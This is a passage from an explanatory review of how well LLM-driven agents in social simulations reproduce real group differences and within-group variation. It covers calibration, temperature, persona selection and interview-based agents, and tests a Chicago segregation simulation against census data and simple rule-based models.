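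**Model.** Ratto also found that models could misrepresent the same group in different ways on the same question. Wang and colleagues compared a smaller and a larger model from each of five families, and the larger one always reproduced more of the Pew differences, by 6 to 18 percentage points. But in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a higher stereotyping index than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Both results would make sense if more capable models respond more strongly to the profile. That would widen the gaps between groups, making compressed gaps more accurate and exaggerated ones less accurate. Neither study tested this explanation, but it is a reason not to assume that future models will solve the problem.

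The most extreme US examples of exaggeration involve political views, which the profiles stated but a census doesn't record. A profile with only census attributes may therefore produce less political exaggeration, unless the model infers a person's politics from race, education and neighbourhood. The earlier answers in Wang and colleagues' prompts are a less likely cause of compression, because removing them barely changed the share of reproduced differences.

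Asking a model for one best guess can exaggerate differences between groups, because the most accurate guess for every member of a group is the group's most common answer. If 45% of group A and 55% of group B would say yes, a model with accurate figures could answer no for everyone in A and yes for everyone in B, turning a 10-point gap into a 100-point gap. Wang and colleagues avoided this by calculating the probability a model assigned to each possible answer. But *When Synthetic Users Fail* still found exaggeration when prompts asked for probabilities, so best-guess prompts explain only part of it.

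On a question with a numerical scale, a simulation can shrink the gap between group averages while raising η², the share of variance that group membership explains. Suppose two equally sized groups of real respondents average 2.8 and 3.2 on a five-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.2 within each group. Group membership explains 2.7% of the variance. If a simulation produces averages of 2.9 and 3.1 and a standard deviation of only 0.2 within each group, the gap is half its real size, but group membership explains 20% of the variance. A researcher could correctly report either that the simulation understates the gap or that it makes group membership too predictive. It is best to publish the gap, η² and the variance within each group together.

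### Changing one field at a time

Comparing group averages can show that a gap is wrong, but not which words in the profile caused it. If low-income agents in a simulation are also younger and less educated, any of the three attributes could be responsible. A counterfactual swap isolates one attribute. The researcher runs a profile, changes only one field, such as "rents" to "owns", and runs it again. The average change in the answers shows how strongly that field affects them.

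Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, made such swaps with 37 LLMs, including recent ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their human data came from 263 employees in Lithuania who had answered 68 questions about changes at work, their engagement and their performance. The models received the profiles of 100 of these people and filled in the questionnaire for each. The researchers then changed the role, education or gender in the profiles and had the models answer again.

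They grouped the answers into 12 scales and divided each shift by the standard deviation (SD) of the human scores, which puts the models and the people on the same footing:

| Field changed | Average shift in the models | Range across models | Average human difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager or not | 0.49 SD | 0.18–0.98 | 0.46 SD |
| University or secondary education | 0.33 SD | 0.14–0.64 | 0.44 SD |
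| Woman or man | 0.06 SD | 0.01–0.15 | None detected |

For role and education, the differences between groups in the models' answers had the same direction as the human differences more than 99% of the time. On average the models did not exaggerate these differences, a much better result than the studies of political and social attitudes would suggest. Workplace research often compares managers with other staff, so the models may have learned this pattern from published work.

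But individual models differ widely from the average. Across the 12 scales, one model's typical reaction to the manager label was less than half the human difference, and another's was more than double it. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite shifted by 1.38 SD on one measure of performance, compared with a real difference of 0.64 SD. Researchers will usually run a simulation with one model, so the average of 37 is little evidence that their results will be accurate.

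The human side of the comparison is also uncertain. The education figure rests on 15 people with secondary education, and none of its 12 differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The smallest difference the survey could reliably detect was typically about 0.45 SD, so it would have missed a real gender difference of 0.06 SD and cannot prove that men and women are the same. The study does show that the models' reaction to gender was small.

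Swapping one field in a profile holds the other fields constant, so its effect should be compared with a difference between real groups that also holds them constant. Suppose owners are 20 percentage points more likely than renters to oppose a development, and half of that gap arises because owners are older. Changing "rents" to "owns" in an otherwise identical profile should then raise the likelihood of opposition by 10 points. If it raises it by 20, the swap seems to match the survey, but the gap between owners and renters in the simulated town will be 30 points once the effect of age is added.

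The swap should therefore be compared with an adjusted difference from a regression that includes the other profile fields. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used unadjusted differences. If the managers in their sample are also more educated or have been in their jobs longer, a shift of 0.49 SD could be an exaggeration even though it is close to the unadjusted difference of 0.46.

Some studies divide the average shift by how much the shifts vary from person to person. This can make a trivial effect look large, because a model that moves everyone by the same tiny amount has almost no variation in its shifts. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gender effect was 0.40 by that measure, the highest of any model, but the actual shift was only 0.10 SD. Studies also need to run some profiles twice without changing anything, because the difference between these runs shows how large a shift can arise by chance.

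Simulations that use archetypes or stored decisions may already contain the swaps. The 96 profiles in the flu simulation include 48 pairs that differ only in income, so a researcher can compare their stored answers without any new prompts. With five answers per profile, the difference within one pair has a standard error of about 30 points, which is too large for a single pair to be useful. Averaging the difference over all 48 pairs reduces the standard error to about 4 points.

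Agents that pass a swap test can still be unrealistic in other ways. In the same audit, a simple classifier could almost always distinguish the models' questionnaires from human ones. On an overall measure of similarity to the human data, the best LLM scored 0.81, a Gaussian copula fitted to 163 other employees scored 0.82, and the real answers of the 100 people scored 0.89.

### What the remedies cost

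**Removing race or another attribute.** If an agent's profile omits race, the word can't affect the model's answers. At best, this gives racial groups the same answers when their other attributes match, and only if nothing else in the profile hints at race. In the two-group example, it would replace 10% and 90% with 50% for both, which is far better than the stereotype but misses the real 10-point gap.

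That loss is larger where the real gap is larger. When Wang and colleagues cut the profile from 15 fields to ten, dropping religion among others, the share of religious differences that the median model reproduced fell from 23% to 13%. In the Chicago model, hiding race changed whether segregation rose or fell. Removing a field also doesn't guarantee neutrality, since a surname, a neighbourhood or a combination of income and education can suggest race. Removing one makes most sense where good data show no adjusted difference between the groups.

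**Instructing the model to be neutral** takes little effort, but an instruction such as "avoid stereotypes" doesn't specify which differences are real. It may reduce an accurate gap along with an invented one, or move every answer towards the middle of the scale. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that neither an explicit instruction to avoid bias nor examples of real people's answers closed the gap between synthetic and human questionnaires. They tested the overall pattern of answers, not only differences between groups, so an instruction might still help with a particular stereotype. A researcher who tries one should rerun the swaps for differences known to be real, as well as for the one that looks wrong.

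**Calibrating to survey data.** Where a survey has measured the behaviour, a program can adjust the model's probabilities to fit. The simplest version multiplies each group's distance from the average by a constant k:

adjusted p_g = p + k(p_g − p).

In the two-group example, k = 0.125 turns 10% and 90% into 45% and 55%. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) tested a form of calibration on 15 models and found that it brought the simulated distributions an average of 16.3% closer to human opinion. Adding demographic attributes to the prompt did not consistently improve the match.

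Calibration requires a survey, and a value of k found on one question may not work on another. If a researcher found k = 0.125 on a question where the model exaggerated the gap, then used it on one where the model produced only a fifth of the real gap, the result would be a fortieth of the real gap. A reversed gap needs a negative k, which a researcher can't know without data on that question. Calibration is also easier for archetypes, which have a probability to adjust, than for agents that hold conversations and choose among many actions.

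When no version of the prompt gets a difference between groups right, Wang and colleagues suggest correcting the model's estimate with a small new survey. Suppose the model estimates that 90% of group B supports a policy. A researcher surveys 200 members of the group and finds that 55% support it, while the model predicted 90% for those same people. The researcher then subtracts 35 points from the model's estimate for the group. The corrected estimate has a standard error of about 3.5 points, which is no more precise than using the 200 answers alone unless the model can predict which individuals will say yes.

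If a good survey of the behaviour exists, researchers can calibrate the agents to it, which keeps real differences between groups that removing the demographic attribute would erase. Without such a survey, they can remove the attribute, or run the simulation with and without it and report how much the result changes, but neither approach measures the size of the real difference.

### A test procedure

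1. Before running the model, write down the group differences that could change the conclusion. For a map of flu reporting, these might be differences by income, education and race.
2. Find a survey of the behaviour, or of the closest behaviour available, and record each real gap with its margin of error. Use a regression to calculate the adjusted gap as well. If no survey exists, label the simulated gap as untested.
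3. Collect the agents' decisions before they interact, because interaction can widen a gap or hide it. Use enough agents per group that chance can't produce a large gap, or compare the model's probabilities directly.
4. Classify each gap as reproduced, exaggerated, reversed, invented or compressed. Report the number in each category, because an average error can conceal reversals. In Wang and colleagues' tests, giving Llama 3.1 8B the demographic profiles reduced its average error but reversed 104 more differences.
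5. Calculate the share of variance between groups in both the survey and the simulation.
6. Swap one field at a time and compare the shift with the adjusted gap. Repeat some unchanged profiles to measure the noise.
7. Repeat the test with a second model and a reworded prompt. Changes that shouldn't matter sometimes do. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, reversing the order of the answer options changed about 10% of predictions on the US survey.
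8. Apply any remedy, then repeat steps 3 to 6 on questions that played no part in choosing it.
9. Compare the simulated rate for each group with the survey's overall average. Every simulation that reports differences between groups should come closer to the real group rates than this average does. If it doesn't, publish only the overall result, provided that it matches the survey, and leave out the breakdown by group. If it does, compare it with a regression on the same attributes, which is cheaper to run and easier to inspect.

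## Measuring and restoring variation within groups

The street of 101 households, where the spread of limits decided how many left, is a variation on a model of crowds that the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1978. In his example, each of 100 people joins a riot once a certain number of others have joined. If the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, everyone joins, but nobody would join if all 100 people had the average threshold of 49.5.

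The outcome can change even if most of the variation remains. Suppose the thresholds in a large crowd follow a bell curve, and the average person joins once 25% of the crowd has. Starting from zero, the riot grows until it reaches a share n for which

n = F(n),

where F(n) is the share of people whose threshold is n or lower. If the standard deviation of the thresholds is 13 percentage points, about 3% of people start without any encouragement and nearly everyone ends up joining. If it is 12 points, about 2% start and the riot stalls at 4% of the crowd. A survey that measured only the average threshold would find no difference between the two crowds.

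### Where flattening comes from

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) found that four LLMs, the most capable of which was GPT-4, flattened groups, meaning that their answers varied too little within a group. They gave the models 16 identities, such as Black woman, Baby Boomer and person with impaired vision, and collected 100 answers per identity to open questions on subjects such as immigration. They compared these with answers from 3,200 people, measuring how much the wording and meaning varied and how many distinct positions each group took.

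One of GPT-4's answers suggests how this happens. Answering as a person with impaired vision, it said its views on immigration came more from sounds and words than from pictures of crowds at the border. Real people with poor eyesight presumably disagree about immigration for much the same reasons as everyone else. GPT-4 had been given only that one attribute, so it built the answer around it.

Training on human feedback is a more likely cause of low variation within groups than learning from text. In this later stage of training, a model learns to give answers that human raters prefer, and nothing in the process protects minority opinions. Wang and colleagues make no claim about this stage. They blame the way models learn from text, which they think rewards the likelier answer and discourages a wide range of others. That explanation is incomplete. If 60% of a group's writing takes one position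 and 40% takes another, the usual training loss is lowest for a model that predicts 60% and 40%, and higher for one that predicts 90% and 10%.

**Sparse profiles.** Agents with the same few attributes get identical prompts.

**Low temperature.** An LLM gives each possible answer a probability. Before picking an answer, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is a setting called temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% stay the same at T = 1 but become 78%, 20% and 2% at T = 0.5. When T is near zero, the program almost always picks the most probable answer.

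**Reuse.** With archetypes, thousands of agents share one set of answers, however varied the real people they represent.

### Evidence from identical prompts

*When Synthetic Users Fail* ran the same prompts twice at a temperature of 1. On the US survey, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer in only 1.1% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 2.6%. Running two agents with the same profile is the same as running one prompt twice, so they would agree 97–99% of the time. Real people with the same demographics agree far less. The study's best statistical predictor, a regression on the same seven attributes, predicted 62% of people's answers correctly. If the most common answer among similar people fits only about 62% of them, two of these people probably agree no more than about 62% of the time.

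The study concludes that LLMs stereotype groups, "not flatten them", but it uses "flatten" to mean blurring the differences between groups. Its main finding suggests that LLMs may still flatten the differences within each group. On a yes-or-no question that evenly divides a population, two people with the same politics agree about 51% of the time if political views explain 1.5% of the variance, as they do for Americans' confidence in banks. They agree about 84% of the time if political views explain 67%, as in the most extreme simulated case.

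High accuracy on individual answers does not show that an LLM reproduces the variation within demographic groups. The study compared four LLMs with a lookup table that gives everyone in a group the group's most common answer. The table has no variation within groups, yet it got 58.9% of answers right on the US survey, and none of the LLMs did better. On the international survey, it was 11 to 22 percentage points more accurate than the LLMs. A researcher who chooses a prompt or model by how many individual answers it gets right may therefore be selecting for answers that vary too little within groups.

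### How often researchers check

In *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 21 simulation studies from 2023 to 2025. Fourteen compared their agents with human data. All 14 checked averages, but only nine checked variance, and seven of those nine found too little. Of the other two, one used its variance measure to test whether the simulation was robust, without comparing it with real data, and the other reported how variance changed with the number of agents. None of the 21 studies claimed that its agents varied as much as people do.

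Nine of the studies addressed questions that depend heavily on variation, such as how opinions polarise, and only four of those checked both the average and the variance. The reviewers chose papers from leading AI conferences and highly cited work, so the counts cover prominent studies, not the whole field.

An example from Wu and colleagues' earlier work shows what checking only the average can miss. In the beauty contest game, each player guesses a number, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average guess wins. GPT-4's most common guesses were 33, 50 and 66, the same as people's, but it chose the numbers in between much less often.

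Wu and colleagues would still accept a simulation with too little variance if its averages are right and its claims are limited to broad patterns, such as whether segregation appears at all. Schelling's board supports this view, since it produces segregation even when every counter follows the same rule. But whether the riot happens at all depends on the spread of thresholds. For tipping points like this one, Wu and colleagues too ask researchers to check the variance first.

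### Differences between agents and random variation

Like the weekly decisions to isolate, a group's answers can vary because its members have lasting differences or because the program draws each answer at random. The total variance can be the same either way.

To separate the two, a researcher can ask every agent in a group the same question K times, clearing its memory in between. Then

random variance = the average variance of each agent's own answers,

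variance between agents = the variance of the agents' averages − (random variance / K).

For a yes-or-no question asked twice, the random variance is half the share of agents who change their answer. If every agent answered by tossing a coin, half would change, and the random variance would be 0.25, the most that a yes-or-no question allows. In one study that asked 1,052 Americans the same questions twice, two weeks apart, participants gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. Some of the changes were probably slips and others real changes of mind, but people are less consistent than the two Claude models were.

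The distinction can decide the outcome of a simulation. In the crowd with a standard deviation of 12 points, the riot stalls at 4% because each agent's threshold stays fixed. If each agent instead draws a new threshold from the same bell curve every day, and anyone who joins stays, the riot keeps growing. The thresholds are as varied on any one day as before, but each day more people draw a threshold low enough to join. The share taking part rises from 2% on the first day to 9% on the third and 37% on the fifth, and everyone has joined by the seventh.

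### What each remedy changes

| Remedy | What it changes | Do agents keep their differences? |
|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature | How the program draws an answer | No |
| Asking for probabilities | The model gives a chance for each answer instead of one best guess | Only if the program stores a permanent random number for each agent |
| Several models | Which model answers for an agent | Yes, but each model adds only one type |
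| Selected profiles | Which descriptions enter the population | Yes |
| Interviews or long surveys | What the prompt says about each agent | Yes |

### Higher temperature and probabilities

Raising the temperature spreads answers over every option, whether or not real people hold those views. Suppose 70% of a group choose the first of three answers, 28% the second and 2% the third, while the model gives them 98%, 1% and 1%. At a temperature of 2, these become 83%, 8% and 8%. The overall variation has increased, but the second answer is still far too rare and the third is now about four times as common as in the real group.

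*Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* tested the effect of temperature by having three models answer a personality questionnaire 5,000 times without a profile. At a temperature of 0 the answers were all the same, and at 1 they still clustered in a small part of the human range. Wang and colleagues also found that a higher temperature reduced flattening but didn't remove it.

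A higher temperature can also hide differences that a profile conveys. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) simulated real people from their survey answers. The correlation between simulated and real answers rose from 0.20 at a temperature of 0.7 to 0.23 at a temperature of 0, because the simulated answers had less random noise.

Asking a model for the probability of each answer, instead of a single answer, works better for matching a whole population. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, this reduced the gap between the simulated and real distributions on the US survey from 0.056–0.090 to 0.011–0.023, where 0 is a perfect match. The smallest model often couldn't follow the format, and 85% of its replies on the international survey were unusable. The probabilities also exaggerated the differences between groups, so a good overall match doesn't mean that the spread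 within each group is right.

### Giving agents different models

Running agents on different models gives them lasting differences, since each agent can keep the same model throughout the simulation. But the number of models limits the number of agent types, and differences between companies' models may not resemble differences between people. Wu and colleagues cite studies in which agents running on several models still settled on a few strategies.

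*Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (Shirani and Bayati, 2025) describes LLM-SocioPol, a simulator that chooses each agent's language model based on the agent's demographics. It recreates a 2012 study in which Facebook showed 61 million people messages about voting. The simulator gives 20,000 agents profiles from US census data compiled in 1994 and places them at random in a real Twitter network. Claude Sonnet 4 assigns each agent a political stance, such as "moderate swing voter", based on its demographics. Agents with more education and more mentally demanding jobs get GPT-4.1, and the others get the weaker GPT-4.1-Mini or GPT-4.1-Nano. Shirani and Bayati justify this by citing evidence that political knowledge varies across the population.

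The simulation reproduced the main pattern of the Facebook study. A message naming contacts who planned to vote raised simulated turnout by 5.6% on average, and a plain reminder raised it by 1.2%. In the Facebook study, the social message raised turnout by less, and the plain reminder had no detectable effect.

The three models make agents differ, but mostly between groups. Two graduates in similar jobs will tend to get the same model, so the method adds little variety among graduates. It also assumes that people with less education think like a weaker LLM. A weaker model may misread the prompt, lose track of earlier events or follow a slogan too literally, which are different faults from those of an uninformed voter. If less educated agents then respond more strongly to a message, the researcher can't tell whether education or the choice of model caused it.

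The stance adds a second assumption because a model inferred it from the agent's demographics, and it includes how likely the agent is to vote, which is the behaviour under study. The fixed stance keeps each agent's behaviour consistent from day to day, but agents with similar demographics will tend to get similar stances.

Every run in the main results mixes the three models, so they don't show what effect the mixture had. One test would keep the same number of agents on each model but assign the models at random. If the gap in turnout between education groups shrinks, the original assignment created part of it.

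### Selecting profiles that match human personalities

*Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* draws its variety from real people. Its more than 160,000 profiles summarise posts by bloggers and users of Reddit and Twitter. An LLM answers a personality questionnaire in the role of each person, and a program then selects profiles whose answers, taken together, resemble those of one million real people.

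The first stage, importance selection, uses the same kind of ratio as reweighting to official figures, but compares how common a set of answers x is in the two populations:

w(x) = density of human answers near x / density of profile answers near x.

The program ranks the profiles by weight and discards the bottom 30%.

The second stage uses optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. Each remaining profile carries an equal share of the population, and the program has to distribute those shares among the real people so that each person also receives an equal share. The cost of assigning profile i to person j is

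C_ij = Σ ω_k (x_ik − y_jk)²,

where x and y are their answers to question k and ω_k is the weight of that question. An extra term in the calculation spreads the assignments out, which makes the solution easier to compute. Where there are more cheerful profiles than cheerful people, the program has to assign some of them to people who are quite unlike them, which raises their average cost. It then draws the final set at random, giving a profile with average cost c a chance proportional to exp(−c/τ), where τ controls how strongly the draw favours cheap profiles.

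The table gives the average error over four measures of distance from the human personality scores and three LLMs:

| Population | Error |
|---|---|
| No profile, temperature 0 | 1.15 |
| No profile, temperature 1 | 0.92 |
| Profiles from NVIDIA's Nemotron collection | 0.42 |
| Random selection from the social media profiles | 0.26 |
| Selection by the two-stage method | 0.19 |

Most of the improvement comes from using profiles of real people. The two-stage selection cut the remaining error by 29% on the questionnaire that the program used to choose the profiles, but on three other psychological questionnaires it cut the error by only 5% compared with a random selection from the same pool. The correlations between personality traits also differed from the human ones by 0.42 on average, so the agents can combine traits in unrealistic ways even if each trait has a realistic spread.

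The human data come from people in 223 countries and regions who took a personality test, not from the residents of one city. Selecting profiles by personality alone could also undo their match with the census. A researcher could avoid this by selecting separately within each age, sex and education group, if the pool has enough profiles in each.

### Two-hour interviews

Interviews add facts about a person that demographic data doesn't include. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, on subjects from their childhood to their views on society. The same people answered surveys and played games for money, then repeated these tasks two weeks later. The 79.5% figure above comes from these two rounds. The researchers, several of whom had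 built Smallville, first used GPT-4o and have since rerun the study with Claude Opus 5.5. Three of them co-founded a company that develops such simulations.

The table compares agents given only demographic profiles with agents given the interview and the survey answers, except the ones they had to predict.

| Result on the General Social Survey | Demographics | Interview and survey | Real people |
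|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, relative to real people | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average strength of correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Average strength of correlation with political ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Answers that match the person's own | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% after two weeks |

The richer profiles recovered a little over half of the missing spread. The two rows of correlations measure another kind of lost variety. With demographics alone, an agent's ideology largely determines its other opinions, so few agents hold unusual combinations of views, such as a conservative who wants stricter gun laws. The interviews and surveys removed about 60% of the excess correlation.

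A ratio of 0.87 may still be too low for a simulation with a tipping point. If the real thresholds have a standard deviation of 13 points, the simulated thresholds have one of 11.3. Nearly everyone in the real crowd joins, but only about 2% of the simulated crowd does.

The ratio of 0.70 probably also understates the loss of variation within demographic groups, because it covers the whole sample. Suppose demographics explain 10% of the variance among real people but 40% among the agents. If the total variance among real people is 1, the variance within groups is 0.9 for people and 0.7² × 0.6, or 0.29, for agents. The agents' standard deviation within groups is then only 57% of the real one. Researchers should therefore calculate the ratio separately for each group.

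Agents given a paragraph that the participant had written about themselves matched 59.7% of answers, about the same as agents given only demographics. Removing a random 80% of each interview transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%, so a full interview may be unnecessary. But a short interview might not do as well as the cut transcripts, because it would cover fewer subjects than a random fifth of a long one.

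Park and colleagues also trained an open model on other participants' answers. Using interviews and surveys, it reached 75.2% accuracy and removed more of the distortions than Claude did. In the games, it had a smaller average error than any of the Claude agents, even though it gave nearly everyone the same answer. As with the lookup table, giving everyone a typical answer improved accuracy but removed the variety.

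Newer models don't necessarily preserve more of the variation within groups. GPT-4o with demographic profiles lost little variance, while the much more recent Claude Opus 5.5 lost a good deal. A researcher who switches models should measure the variation again.

### Digital twins

Peng and colleagues had less success with nearly as much information. They built digital twins, each simulating one real person using that person's answers to more than 500 questions on subjects including personality, reasoning and money. They then ran 19 new studies with the real people and their twins, covering 164 outcomes such as attitudes to hiring by algorithm. The twins' answers varied less than the humans' on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

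| Prompt | Accuracy | Correlation with the real person |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| No personal information | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, no LLM | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The row without personal information is a useful control. Everyone gets the same profile, so answers can differ only because of the temperature or because some people saw different versions of the questions. The extra answers raised the correlation by helping the model rank people, but hardly brought its answers closer to theirs.

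The twins' answers were also closer to the model's answers without a profile than to their own humans' answers. This comparison is a little unfair because people's answers fluctuate, so even a perfect twin would miss some. Park and colleagues' agents with only demographics showed the same pattern, matching the model's generic answers 75% of the time and the person's 61%. Agents with interviews and surveys matched the generic answers 64% of the time and the person's 73%.

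The two studies probably disagree because Park and colleagues mostly predicted social attitudes from interviews and surveys about similar subjects, while Peng and colleagues tested new situations. The choice of model is a less likely explanation, since Peng and colleagues also tried newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, without getting better results overall. In Park and colleagues' study, too, richer profiles didn't improve predictions of how people would play the games.

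### From interviews to a census population

Nobody can interview a whole city, but a program could give each synthetic resident the interview of a real person with a similar age, sex, education and income, much as it copies whole records from microdata. With 1,052 interviews and 8.4 million New Yorkers, about 8,000 agents would share each interview. The agents would still be far more varied than those in the flu simulation, which had 96 profiles.

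Small groups would gain the least from interviews. People without a high school degree made up only 2.3% of Park and colleagues' sample, against a target of 10.6%, so about 24 interviews would have to represent the whole group. The interviews are not public, so other researchers would have to collect their own.

Interviews may also fail to reveal the thresholds that drive a model like Granovetter's. *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (虎嗅网, 2026) describes HugAgent, a test from MIT and other institutions in which LLMs predicted how 54 people would respond when circumstances changed. Interviews raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 40% to 63%, but more rounds of interviewing lowered another model's from 62% to 59%. On healthcare, GPT-4o correctly predicted whether a person would change their mind only 49% of the time, though when it predicted a change, it got the direction right 89% of the time.

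If a simulation depends on when people change their behaviour, survey data on this is likely to be more useful than a long life story. Without such data, a researcher can increase the variation between agents and check whether the result changes. For example, if the standard deviation of a numerical trait, such as a threshold, is 70% of the real figure within each group, the program can multiply each agent's distance from its group's average by 1/0.7, or 1.43. This keeps the averages the same and gives each agent a lasting difference. The researcher still won't know which agents should be more cautious, but if a riot occurs only after the adjustment, the original result depended on the missing variation.

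## Testing the running simulation against a real city

Agents that answer well individually can still produce a city unlike the real one once they react to one another. Researchers therefore have to compare the whole simulation with the place it represents, and find out why the two agree or differ. Many skip this step. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) reports that the main test in 22 of the 35 studies reviewed in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) was whether the agents' behaviour looked believable.

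Zhang and colleagues tested the Chicago segregation model in SocioVerse2 much more rigorously. They compared its results with a census, five rule-based models, and versions of the simulation that lacked one component.

### The dissimilarity index

The main measure in the Chicago study is the dissimilarity index,

D = ½ Σ |bᵢ/B − wᵢ/W|,

where bᵢ and wᵢ are the numbers of Black and White residents in tract i, and B and W are the city totals. This is the total variation distance again, now between the places where two groups live. It is 0 if both groups are spread across the tracts in the same way and 1 if they share no tract.

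Take an invented city with two tracts:

| | Black residents | White residents |
|---|---|---|
| North | 80 | 40 |
| South | 20 | 160 |
| City | 100 | 200 |

North has 80% of the city's Black residents and 20% of its White residents, and South has the rest. The index is ½ × (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6. If 60% of the city's Black residents moved from North to South, the index would fall to zero.

The index doesn't depend on which tract is which. If everyone in North swapped places with everyone in South, it would still be 0.6, so a simulation can match it with every group in the wrong neighbourhood. It also doesn't show the racial makeup residents see around them, which researchers measure with isolation, the Black share of the tract where the average Black resident lives. North is two-thirds Black and South one-ninth, so isolation in this city is 0.8 × 0.67 + 0.2 × 0.11, or 0.56.

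### How the Chicago simulation works

Zhang and colleagues sorted Chicago's households into 241 archetypes by race, income, family type and type of neighbourhood. They represented the city's 2.65 million residents with 19,235 weighted agents, about one for every 138 people, and placed them across the 781 tracts to match the 2010 census. Then they moved 15% of the households at random and ran the simulation for 15 steps to see whether the original pattern returned. They did this five times with different random seeds.

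Besides census data, each archetype has a rate of moving, an ideal share of own-group neighbours, and weights for seven considerations: racial composition, housing cost, schools, safety, transport, social ties and distance to work. The researchers set these values using nine published sociological studies.

At each step, DeepSeek-V3 judges whether households of a given archetype in a given tract are content and, if not, where they might go. A full run takes about 275,000 calls to the model. To prevent runaway sorting, the program limits how many households of each race can move in a step and how many can enter a tract. It also excludes destinations that exceed a ceiling on households of the mover's own race.

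### Results

| Measure | After the displacement | After 15 steps | 2010 census | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black–White dissimilarity | 0.716 | 0.782 | 0.835 | 55% |
| Hispanic–White dissimilarity | 0.500 | 0.577 | 0.608 | 71% |
| Asian–White dissimilarity | 0.423 | 0.435 | 0.434 | All of a very small gap |
| Black isolation | 0.658 | 0.700 | 0.797 | 30% |

The Black–White and Hispanic–White dissimilarity indices rose steadily. The number of agents that moved in each step fell from about 1,050 to about 250, so the population was settling. All three dissimilarity indices ended within six percentage points of the census values, but Black isolation was almost ten points below the census value.

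The five runs agreed closely, with a margin of error of 0.005 on the final Black–White index. That margin covers differences in the random displacement and in the model's sampled replies, but not the effect of using a different prompt or LLM.

Zhang and colleagues also count the steady rise as a success in tracking change over time. The rise shows that the simulation is stable, but there is no real trend to compare it with, because Chicago never had 15% of its households randomly reshuffled.

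### A start close to the answer

Moving 15% of each group at random should leave about 85% of the original separation. For the Black–White index, that is 0.85 × 0.835, or 0.71, almost exactly its value at the start of the runs. If every household had then stayed where it was, the index would have been 0.119 below the census value. The LLM's decisions reduced that error to 0.053. The Asian–White index started very close to its census value, so its good final figure shows only that the households' moves didn't push it too far past that value.

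A rough calculation suggests that the simulated tracts matched the real ones better at the start than after 15 steps. If 85% of each tract's residents at the start were the original ones and the rest resembled the city average, the simulated racial shares should have explained well over 90% of the variation in the real ones. After 15 steps they explained 79%, which Zhang and colleagues present as a sign that the geography had recovered too. The moves may therefore have brought the citywide index closer to the census while making individual tracts less accurate, for example by tipping mixed tracts towards one group. Reporting the match at step 0 would show whether the tracts became less accurate.

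Returning to a pattern after a small disturbance is also easier than producing the pattern. A harder test would start from random locations, where the index is about 0.05, or from the 2000 census, and check whether the simulation reproduces the pattern of Chicago in 2010.

### Comparison with simple rules

Zhang and colleagues ran five rule-based models on the same map, ten times each:

| How households decide | Final Black–White index | Distance from the census |
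|---|---|---|
| Random reassignment | about 0.05 | −0.79 |
| Schelling's rule with a threshold of one-half, random destination nearby | 0.743 | −0.092 |
| The same rule, best destination nearby | 0.788 | −0.047 |
| A separate threshold for each archetype | 0.875 | +0.040 |
| A utility rule | 0.839 | +0.004 |
| LLM | 0.782 | −0.053 |

The utility rule scores each possible tract by a weighted sum of racial fit, safety, schools, transport, amenities and housing cost, with weights taken from the archetypes. Its Black–White index almost exactly matches the census. Schelling's rule with the best nearby destination needs only one number and does about as well as the LLM.

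The case for the LLM depends on the results for all three pairs of groups. The utility rule and the separate thresholds both made Asian and White households more segregated than they really are. According to the researchers, only the LLM moved both large gaps in the right direction while keeping the Asian–White index where it should be. Its households also settled down, whereas under every rule households were still moving at step 15 as often as the program allowed.

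This is a real advantage, but the comparison may not be quite even. The researchers applied the same move budgets, tract capacities and inflow caps to the rules, but they don't list the own-race ceilings among the shared limits. If the rules ran without these ceilings, that could explain some of the overshoot. Testing the utility rule with the ceilings added would take little computing. If it then matched all three indices, there would be little reason to make 275,000 LLM calls.

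### What the three ablations establish

An ablation reruns a simulation with one component removed. Zhang and colleagues ran three ablations in a connected area of 218 tracts and compared each with an unchanged simulation of the same area.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove racial information from the prompt | The Black–White index fell by 0.033 instead of rising by 0.110 |
| Remove the limits on moving | Segregation overshot the census values |
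| Shuffle the tracts' other attributes, such as safety and schools | About 60% of the recovery remained |

They conclude that racial information sets the direction of the change, the limits set the stopping point, and the other attributes affect the pace.

The race-blind result mainly shows that the prompt matters. The utility rule would probably also fail to restore segregation if it gave racial fit zero weight, because households that ignore race when they move tend to mix the groups.

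The LLM's main advantage over the rules was that its households stopped near the right level, but they no longer did so once the program's limits on moving were removed. The researchers acknowledge this, and add that the remaining Black–White gap reflects the rates of moving they had set.

The shuffle is probably the most informative of the three. In the real city, safety and school quality vary with racial composition, so a household that moves to a safer tract may also move towards its own group without intending to. Shuffling breaks that link and removes about 40% of the recovery, which suggests that some of the simulated segregation arises this way.

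These percentages may not hold for the whole city. In the unchanged simulation, the Black–White index rose by 0.110 in the smaller area but by only 0.066 across Chicago.

### Were the preferences built in?

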